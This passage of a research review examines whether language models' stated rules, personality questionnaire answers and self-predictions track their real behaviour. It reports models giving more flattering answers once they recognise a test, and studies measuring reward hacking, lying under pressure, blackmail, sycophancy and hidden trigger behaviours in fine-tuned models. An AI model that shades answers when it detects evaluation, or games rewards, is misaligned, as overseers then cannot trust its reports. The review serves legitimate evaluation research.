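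Chance variation in GPT-4's replies could explain one such difference. However, the researchers also ran a Bayesian model, fitted to people's answers, that allows for some labelling errors. Its most probable rule was the correct one for the first list and "not a circle" for the second, which matches GPT-4's answers. This suggests the lists mattered, although they may have differed in more than the number of blue circles.

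Base rates may also have affected the Bayesian model. When the rule was "blue and a circle", the model's most probable rule rejected everything, which was right for 91% of the labels because blue circles were rare. GPT-4 proposed "large and blue", which was right for 85%.

Asking a model to state the rule may also affect its labels. On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 99% of the later objects correctly when it only gave labels and 93% when it also had to state a rule.

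### When the model chooses its own examples

More recent experiments let the model collect its own discovery examples. They adapt a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and then tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The true rule was any increasing sequence, so these triples all fitted and gave them no reason to drop their guess. Only a triple that broke their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them it was too narrow.

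*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. If the hidden rule was "animals", for example, the three opening items might all be vertebrates. On each turn the model stated its current rule, proposed three more items and was told whether they fitted. Almost all of the 12 models tested stated a rule narrower than the true one on more than half of their turns. The opening items probably contributed to this, but the study included no comparison games with opening items drawn from the whole category.

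Models that tested more items outside their current rule found the correct rule more often. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of the items it tested to fit its rule, and it found the correct rule in 75% of games. The models without extended reasoning expected 66% to 82% of their test items to fit, and the best of them found the correct rule in 41% of games. This is a correlation, so a more capable model may be better at both. Even strong models sometimes proposed rules based on coincidences in the sample. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a".

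*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by using prompts to change which number triples the models tried. One prompt asked for a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. Another asked the model to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement. For the six models that reasoned before answering, the share of games in which they found the rule rose from 42% to an average of 56% with the two prompts. For the five that did not, the share was 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

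The prompts usually led models to try more triples that broke their current rule, so a better mix of examples may explain the gains. But the prompts could also have changed how the models reasoned about the same examples. Results for the Qwen3 models show that success doesn't depend only on the mix. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate of all three sizes, even though they then tried proportionally fewer triples that broke their rule.

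### An experiment that would isolate frequency

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only the label balance or the share of discriminating examples and then had current models state the rule. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) instead varied the number of hidden rules, the variety of wording, the sample size and the share of wrong labels. *InductionBench* (2025) found that models' stated rules fitted the data much less often as the number of examples grew, so an experiment on these proportions should keep that number fixed.

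*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) shows how to test whether the balance of positive and negative examples affects a stated rule, and not just labels. It tested conventional rule-learning software, which outputs an explicit rule, on datasets ranging from all positive examples to all negative ones, with the total held at 20 or 50. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a language model.

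The lizard classifier would suit such a test. Each prompt below has 64 strings, and the true rule is "contains lizard".

| Prompt | Accepted, "lizard" first | Accepted, "lizard" later | Rejected, no "lizard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| B | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| C | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| D | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 56 |
| F | 52 | 4 | 8 |

Prompts A to D have the same label balance and differ only in how many strings distinguish "contains" from "starts with". If a model states "starts with" for A and "contains" for B, a single distinguishing string is enough to change the stated rule, and frequency matters only because a random sample may miss such strings. If the model doesn't switch until D, rare examples have too little influence even when the prompt includes them, as may have happened with the blue circles.

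In prompts C, E and F, "contains" fits all 64 strings and "starts with" fits 60, so four strings discriminate between the rules. Only the balance of labels changes across these prompts, so a different stated rule would be evidence that label frequency itself matters. The prompt should explain how the tester chose the strings, because a model might otherwise treat 52 strings that start with "lizard" as a hint about the rule.

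The tester would ask for the rule and for labels in separate conversations, since asking for one may affect the other. The tester would score both on the same new strings, with equal numbers of each kind, and repeat the procedure many times with different words, strings and orders. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, the measured accuracy of one video system ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example the prompt contained. With enough repetitions, the tester could see whether a change in label balance affects the model's labels, its stated rule or both. If only the labels changed, the same stated rule would be accurate for some prompts and wrong for others.

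## Do self-reports change with the number and mix of questions?

When a model has to state a rule, the labelled strings in its prompt are evidence about that rule. A questionnaire about the model itself usually contains no such evidence, but seeing some questions can still change how the model answers others. Most experiments on this use psychological tests written for people, and vary how many questions the model sees at once or how the questions are worded. These experiments don't vary how often each kind of question appears, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of the evaluation distribution.

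### One question per prompt, or twenty

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models a 100-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and negative emotion). The models answered each item on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers split the test into batches of different sizes and started a new conversation for each batch, so a model saw only that batch's items. Each model still answered all 100 items at every batch size, so the number of questions it saw together changed while the overall mix stayed the same.

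The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
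| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction people generally consider desirable. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.2 human standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a person 1.2 standard deviations above the mean would score higher than about 88% of the population.

The other models shifted the same way. With ten questions per prompt instead of one, the average change ranged from 0.12 points for Llama 2 to 0.71 for GPT-4. Llama 3 shifted by 0.67 points, Claude 3 Opus by 0.41 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku by 0.22. Newer and larger models generally shifted more.

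The usual checks on a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. Psychologists check whether answers to items about the same trait agree, and the models' answers agreed well above the usual threshold. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in 11 models. When the models played assigned personas, their Big Five answers were about as consistent as people's, but the scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07.

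Salecha and colleagues did not compare the scores with what the models do, so we can't tell whether the single-question scores are more accurate than the others. The single-question averages are all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale. Perhaps GPT-4 gives noncommittal answers to isolated statements about its personality.

### What could cause the shift?

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. They propose that a model given several items can infer that someone is assessing its personality, and that it adjusts its answers. They ran several tests of this explanation and its rivals.

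Given five randomly chosen items from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. How often a model recognised the survey was only loosely related to how far its scores shifted. Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.41 points, not much more than GPT-3.5's 0.34.

In the most informative test, GPT-4 got one question at a time but was told that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers shifted about as much as they did when it got five questions per prompt without being told about the survey. Two other explanations for the shift are that long prompts change the answers by themselves and that the model keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones. This result weakens both, because neither can apply to a single question, but they could still add to the larger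 shift seen with 20 questions.

Another possible explanation is *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If seeing many items made a model agree more, its extraversion score would rise on items such as "I talk a lot" but fall on items such as "I don't talk a lot". The researchers therefore wrote one version of the test in which agreement always meant more of the trait, and another in which it always meant less. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 in the second, compared with 0.81 in the standard test. The shift in the second version was in the same direction as in the standard test, whereas acquiescence alone would have reversed it.

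Acquiescence doesn't explain the smaller shift very well either. The standard test mixes ordinary and reversed items, so its shift should fall between those of the two tests that use only one kind, but it was slightly larger than both. The reversed items contained negations, which GPT-4 may have handled differently for reasons unrelated to a tendency to agree.

Shuffling the questions made little difference to the shift, so it doesn't depend on a particular order. The shift was about as large with paraphrased questions, so GPT-4 probably wasn't repeating memorised answers to the exact wording. It also persisted when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

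These results support the idea that GPT-4 answers differently when it can tell what the test is, but they are weaker evidence of why. A model might present itself favourably, as a job applicant would. It might also describe the role it was trained for, since developers want assistants to be agreeable, organised and calm. In that case, the context of the questionnaire would have shown which character the questions were about, and the answers could be fairly accurate. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by comparing the model's answers with its behaviour.

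A third possibility is that the model imitates the people who usually fill in such questionnaires. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists average human scores on a different Big Five test: 3.98 for openness, 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.18 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. GPT-4's scores with 20 questions are more desirable than the human average on every trait, so imitating a typical person would not fully explain them.

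### Do newer models show the same shift?

Nobody seems to have repeated the batch-size experiment with a personality test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later study is *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). In April 2025, O'Malley tested four OpenAI models from 2024, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The models completed four health questionnaires while playing "a random member of the public", so their answers describe an imagined person and are not strictly self-reports. Each item went into a separate prompt in one condition, while the model saw the whole questionnaire in the other.

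The table gives the average score over 100 trials with the items asked separately, then over 100 trials with the whole questionnaire given at once. Higher scores are worse on the first three questionnaires and better on the last.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | Published average for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
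| Depression | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly more desirable answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. The two exceptions were on alcohol, where GPT-4o hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. How much each model shifted also depended on the topic. Of the four, o1 shifted least on anxiety and depression but most on alcohol, so no single correction would work for every questionnaire.

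O'Malley considers social desirability the simplest explanation but lists two others. A whole questionnaire might lead the model to write in a more clinical style, or its mixture of items might pull answers towards the middle of the scale. The alcohol scores are evidence against a general pull towards the middle, because the two families of models started at opposite ends of the scale and moved in different directions.

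The published averages suggest another explanation, because all 14 significant shifts towards desirable answers also brought the scores closer to those of real people. Most people are not severely anxious or depressed, so a model that recognises a screening questionnaire might be describing a random member of the public more realistically. O'Malley uses the averages only as a rough reference, since they come from particular populations, but they show why a shift towards desirable answers doesn't always make the answers less accurate.

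More recent models can produce this kind of shift on request. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave nine models 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles and asked them to answer either honestly or in a way that would make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted answers strongly towards desirable ones. The shifts were much smaller when the models had to compare two statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and the answers still largely matched the assigned personas. This format offers a practical remedy, since a model can't improve its image much by choosing between two equally flattering statements. Because the study asked for favourable answers, it doesn't show how often models give them unprompted.

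Asking one question at a time is a weaker safeguard if the prompt still tells the model that it is taking a test. The standard prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) presents a single item but begins by telling the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. A similar statement was enough to shift GPT-4's answers in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether recognising the test affects the answers, a tester has to vary the number of questions and the description of the test separately. O'Malley suggests surrounding the items with neutral filler questions, which would make the questionnaire harder to recognise while keeping the prompt the same length.

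### Different kinds of question about the same trait

The kind of question can also change how models compare with one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used questions designed for AI models instead of people. Some asked about a tendency directly, while others described a scenario. For questions about the same tendency, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. The study did not vary the proportions of the two formats, but if they disagree this much, the proportions must affect a combined score. For example, a model could rate as more cautious than another on a test with mostly direct questions, but less cautious on a test with mostly scenarios.

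Questions that make clear what they measure may also make a model look more consistent than it is. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models' answers to items about the same value agreed less when the items gave fewer clues about what they measured. The profiles from established questionnaires also did not match profiles based on how likely the models were to generate different text. When every item plainly names the trait, a model can answer consistently by recognising the trait, even without a stable underlying tendency.

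Some changes in context have little effect on self-reports. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personas to models and had the models rate themselves during long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the average self-ratings changed by no more than 0.2 points. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The behaviour faded without a matching change in the self-reports, which is another reason not to assume that stable self-reports are accurate.

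### What do numeric ratings measure?

Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state, such as how happy it is, on a numeric scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with measurements inside the network instead of with behaviour. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user.

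The internal measurements came from *probes*, which turn a network's activity into a score for one concept. To build a happiness probe, the researchers told a model to act happy or sad while it answered the same neutral questions. The probe measures how far the network's activity lies in the direction that separates the happy answers from the sad ones. The researchers built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. As a check, they pushed the network's activity along each probe's direction, and a separate model could usually identify from the replies which way they had pushed.

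After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a request to rate one of the four states from 0 to 9. The request appeared only in the copy, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones. They compared the rating with the probe score at several points. An association of 1 in the table would mean that the rating rises by one standard deviation for each standard deviation rise in the probe score.

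| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating, across the four states |
|---|---|
| The model's reply before the request | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| The start of its next ordinary reply | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| The start of its answer to the request | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The rating was only weakly related to the state before the question, which is the state the tester wants to know about. Over the conversations, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe scores fell.

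The request itself also changed the probe scores, with a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations from an ordinary turn. Asking the model to rate the length of its last reply had an equally large effect, so the change doesn't depend on asking about feelings. Both requests used the same template and required a single digit, which may explain the change. Whatever the cause, an unrelated question can alter the internal state that the next question is about, which matters for any questionnaire that keeps earlier questions in the prompt. The personality test *CAPE* (2025) keeps them deliberately, because real conversations also have a history.

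The ratings had some meaning. When the researchers pushed a network's activity towards happiness, for example, the happiness rating usually rose. But the rating for a state was more strongly associated with that state's probe than with the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the happiness probe.

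Martorell and Bianchi also changed who the question was about, much as a generic-subject control does, by asking the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The model's self-ratings had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of "the assistant", presumably itself. Much of what looks like a report on the model's own state could therefore reflect the mood of the conversation.

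These results depend on how well the probes capture the states, which is uncertain. The probe score at the start of the answer might also partly reflect the number the model is about to give, since both come from the same step of computation. Larger models' ratings did not match their earlier states any better, but the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. None of the models could reason before answering, and the study used only one wording of the question for each state.

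### When a category becomes rare

Self-reports can also change with how often a respondent sees each kind of case, because this can change what a word means to them. For example, when members of a category become rare, people start to include cases that they previously left out, an effect psychologists call *prevalence-induced concept change*.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6% for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while the judgements of people who saw a constant mix did not change. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue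 dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. Making blue dots more common had the opposite effect.

The same thing happened with more abstract categories. As threatening faces became rarer, people were more likely to judge neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. A later study, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found a similar but small effect on which symptoms people count as mental illness.

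One explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. When nearly all the dots are purple, a dot between blue and purple is one of the bluest they see.

But people can also apply a category more narrowly when examples of it become rare. Airport screeners and radiologists, for instance, tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can determine whether a category widens or narrows. They reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who didn't learn whether their answers were right called more dots blue, while people who got feedback after every answer called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with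 feedback become more cautious because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, looked for the effect in a small neural network that reads inputs in order and has a short-term memory. The network learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, below and above 0.5. Halfway through training, numbers above 0.5 became rare. On a test with the same imbalance, the network correctly classified all the numbers in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. It had narrowed the rare category, whereas people in the original dot experiment widened theirs.

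The difference may be due more to feedback than to whether the learner is a person or a machine. The network learned from correct labels and then took the test without them. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used shapes, people who first completed a round with feedback showed no widening in the next round without it. The network was also tiny compared with a language model, so it is a poor guide to how a chatbot would behave.

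Neither result shows that the effect occurs in language models' self-reports, and there seems to be no direct test. If it did occur, it could hide real changes in behaviour. Suppose a model reviews 100 of its own replies and counts how many are evasive. An early version gives 50 clearly evasive replies and 20 borderline ones, and counts only the clear ones. A later version gives six clearly evasive replies and 20 borderline ones. If it counts half of the borderline replies, it will report 16 evasive replies instead of six. If it narrows the category instead, it might miss some of the six.

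A direct test would keep the borderline replies the same and change only the share of clear cases among the others. The model would need to judge all the replies in one conversation, because a model with fixed weights carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the tester supplies it. Testers can therefore prevent the effect by starting a new conversation for each reply. Human reviewers can't forget the last reply so easily, and the evidence that rarity changes judgements is much stronger for them than for models.

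## Do self-predictions describe the model or the test set?

Personality questionnaires have no answer key, so researchers can rarely tell whether a model's answers are accurate. Self-predictions are easier to check, but a correct prediction isn't always evidence of self-knowledge. The model may have named the most common answer in the test, or described how AI assistants in general behave.

### Predicting a single reply

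In 2024, Binder and colleagues asked a model hypothetical questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation, at temperature zero so that the model gave its most likely reply. They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the prompt.

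A model can score well on a skewed set of answers by always naming the most common one, so the researchers counted a model as failing unless it beat that strategy. Before any special training, only GPT-4o beat it, and only narrowly.

They then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not in that training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of this gain may have come from the model learning to answer at all, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

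To test whether a model had information about itself that another model could not learn, the researchers trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. A skewed set of answers doesn't easily explain these gaps, because both models were predicting the same replies and either could have guessed the most common one.

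### When training makes behaviour less varied

Skew is a bigger problem when a test compares two sets of behaviour. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its replies to other prompts too, but didn't explicitly teach it about its new behaviour. The discriminating examples are the prompts where its reply changed, since an unchanged reply fits both the old and the new behaviour. On these prompts, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

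However, further training can also make a model's replies less varied, an effect called *mode collapse*. Suppose a model replies with an even number 60% of the time before the training and 80% of the time afterwards. If it always predicted "even", its predictions would match the new behaviour more often than the old, without any self-knowledge.

The researchers corrected for this by removing test examples until the most common answer made up the same share of both sets. In the example, if 800 of 1,000 new replies are even and 200 odd, keeping 300 of the even replies and all 200 odd ones brings the even share back to 60%. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old. The adjusted accuracy is useful for this comparison, but it doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary inputs, which have their own mix of answers.

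The models failed to beat the baseline on properties of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", compared with a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting Llama's response. Developers have more reason to ask about sycophancy than about the second character of a reply, which they can find by running the prompt.

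### Predicting how often a behaviour occurs

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a much larger test of whether models can predict how often they do something. Seven of its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, sycophancy, reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts. The other two used the same simulated conversations with airline customers. One measured how often the model made forbidden bookings or changes, and the other measured how often it transferred the customer to a human agent.

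The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the rest were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

Each evaluation has several conditions and measures a rate in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The researchers asked for a predicted rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

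A model that gives the same number for every condition scores zero, so naming the most common answer doesn't raise its score. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject on sycophancy.

The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations, on conditions that the researchers had kept aside for the final test.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
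|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A different model, Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
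| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average rate, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The generic-subject control, which asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, did at least as well, and the best predictor did not query the model.

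The researchers tested whether the abstract questions failed because the models imagined different situations from those in the test. They had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how models behaved in them. If so, the models' predictions should have fitted the new scenarios better than the original test. They did so only for demographic bias, where the correlation was +0.53 with the new scenarios and +0.35 with the test. A mismatch in situations is therefore less likely to explain the failures in general, although GPT-5.5's idea of a typical situation may differ from that of the model making the prediction.

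### Is any of the answer about the model itself?

The researchers also compared each model's predictions with every other model's behaviour. When the models were given the exact questions, their predictions had an average correlation of +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The gap should have been larger if the predictions drew on special information about the model making them.

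An earlier round of the same study seemed to find a self-prediction advantage, but only on the conditions used for development. On those conditions, models' predictions fitted their own behaviour better by 0.21 on tool misuse and 0.17 on exam accuracy. On the held-back conditions, the differences were −0.11 and +0.03. If Blandfort and Pawar had tested only the development conditions, they could have reported self-knowledge that depended on their choice of conditions.

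In the generic-subject control, the original description addressed the model as "you" even though the final question was about AI in general. When the researchers rewrote the description in the third person, the average correlation was +0.07 for questions about the model and +0.06 for questions about AI in general. The generic question's advantage on abstract descriptions therefore depends on wording, but asking about the model itself gave no clear advantage with either wording.

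On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models did give lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference averaged 15 percentage points, or 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. The lower rates were sometimes more accurate. For reward hacking, the abstract self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

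After the researchers controlled for the other models' average behaviour, the model's self-predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly (+0.12) with its behaviour. This could come from self-knowledge, or from reading the questions carefully and noticing something that the other models' average did not capture.

### How much was there to know?

A low correlation can also mean that the measured rates are unreliable. The sycophancy evaluation used only 20 questions per subject. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a measurement from 20 answers will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even perfect predictions of the true rates would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates.

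The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements from the observed rates and sample sizes and calculated the correlation within each pair. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. When models predicted their own rates from the exact questions, the median score was 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

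The researchers then estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let *c* be the noise ceiling:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that another explains. If *r* is 0.63 and *c* is 0.9, the other models explain (0.63 / 0.9)² = 49% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 51% is specific to this model. The table gives the estimated share for six evaluations, along with the correlations for three kinds of prediction.

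| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Model about itself, exact questions | AI in general, exact questions | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Tool misuse under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Passing airline customers to a person | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
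| Forbidden airline actions | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so a model can predict its own accuracy reasonably well just by judging difficulty. Self-knowledge could add almost nothing to those predictions, so finding no sign of it there is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. At the other extreme, other models' behaviour was useless for predicting forbidden airline actions, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions considerably. The low correlation of +0.11 is therefore stronger evidence that self-knowledge was lacking.

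The evidence is still not conclusive. The airline evaluations had only seven conditions each in the final test, and two unrelated lists of seven numbers will correlate more strongly than 0.75, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty. The models also saw only the start of each conversation and had to guess how the rest would go. Some of the variation may be impossible for any model to report, so the share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain.

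On both airline evaluations, the correlation with the model's behaviour was 0.20 higher when the model was asked about itself than when it was asked the generic question. But the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour about as well as its own answers or better, with correlations of +0.24 and +0.21. The gain may therefore not reflect self-knowledge, even though these evaluations were where there was most to know.

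The headline figures depend strongly on the choice of evaluations. Other models' behaviour had an average correlation of +0.53 with the target model's behaviour, but this would have been +0.86 with only exam accuracy and reward hacking included, and −0.09 with only forbidden airline actions. Direct self-report is less sensitive to this choice, with correlations from −0.11 to +0.19 across the nine evaluations.

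The scoring also leaves out self-reports from models that never misbehave in any condition, because their rates don't vary and the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar dropped nine combinations of model and evaluation for this reason, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on the blackmail evaluation, and six more because the measurements were too noisy. If those two models had predicted 0% for blackmail, they would have been exactly right, but these cases count towards neither the correlations nor the estimates of bias. The study therefore shows that models are poor at saying where their behaviour varies, but not how often a flat "I would never do that" is false.

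### Can training make self-predictions more specific?

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training method on four newer models. The first pair of columns gives accuracy in predicting single replies, and the last gives the average correlation between self-reported and measured rates.

| Model | Always naming the commonest answer | Single replies, before → after | Rates, before → after |
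|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies, with accuracy far above the baseline, but barely improved at predicting rates. The researchers hypothesize that a model can work out a single reply internally and base its prediction on that, while no single step of computation contains its behaviour across many situations.

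Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict, the same problem mode collapse caused in the earlier study. After this training, Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved, but the other models' average became a better predictor of Llama by about the same amount. The whole gain came from Llama's behaviour becoming more typical.

Training on measured rates worked somewhat better. Gemma's correlation on demographic bias rose by 0.41, and greater typicality explained only 0.12 of that rise. But the improvement did not carry over consistently to other evaluations, and the training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to describe.

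### Asking about the behaviour under test

The evidence for self-reports is better when the questions closely match the task. In June 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reported an experiment in which 11 models said how they intended to act in a specific task, such as whether they would flip cards carefully in a card game, and then did the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was +0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to results for people. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour on the same tasks.

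This correlation measures something different from the one in *Strangers to Themselves*. The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task with different settings and system prompts, and checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions showed more of the matching behaviour. In a shared conversation, the model can see what it said earlier and act accordingly. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would use a self-report, the link fell sharply for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias.

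Sycophancy did not carry over from one conversation to the next, so there was little stable behaviour to predict. Implicit bias was much more stable, but in the shared conversation its correlation with stated intention was −0.59, meaning that a model tended to give more stereotyped answers when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. A self-report can therefore be a useful predictor even when its content is misleading, if someone has already measured the direction of the relationship.

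In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński instead made the reporting method specific to the model. They worked with eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had learned a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French when the prompt contains a certain marker, and the eighth was a control without one. For each version, they trained an adapter, a small addition to the network, to help the model report what it had learned.

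They first compared the network's activity on its own training examples with its activity on ordinary prompts. The average difference gave a direction in the network's internal space that should represent the learned behaviour. They then trained the adapter to keep the activity near this direction while the model answered general questions about itself. They added a constraint so that the model would describe the behaviour in English instead of performing it.

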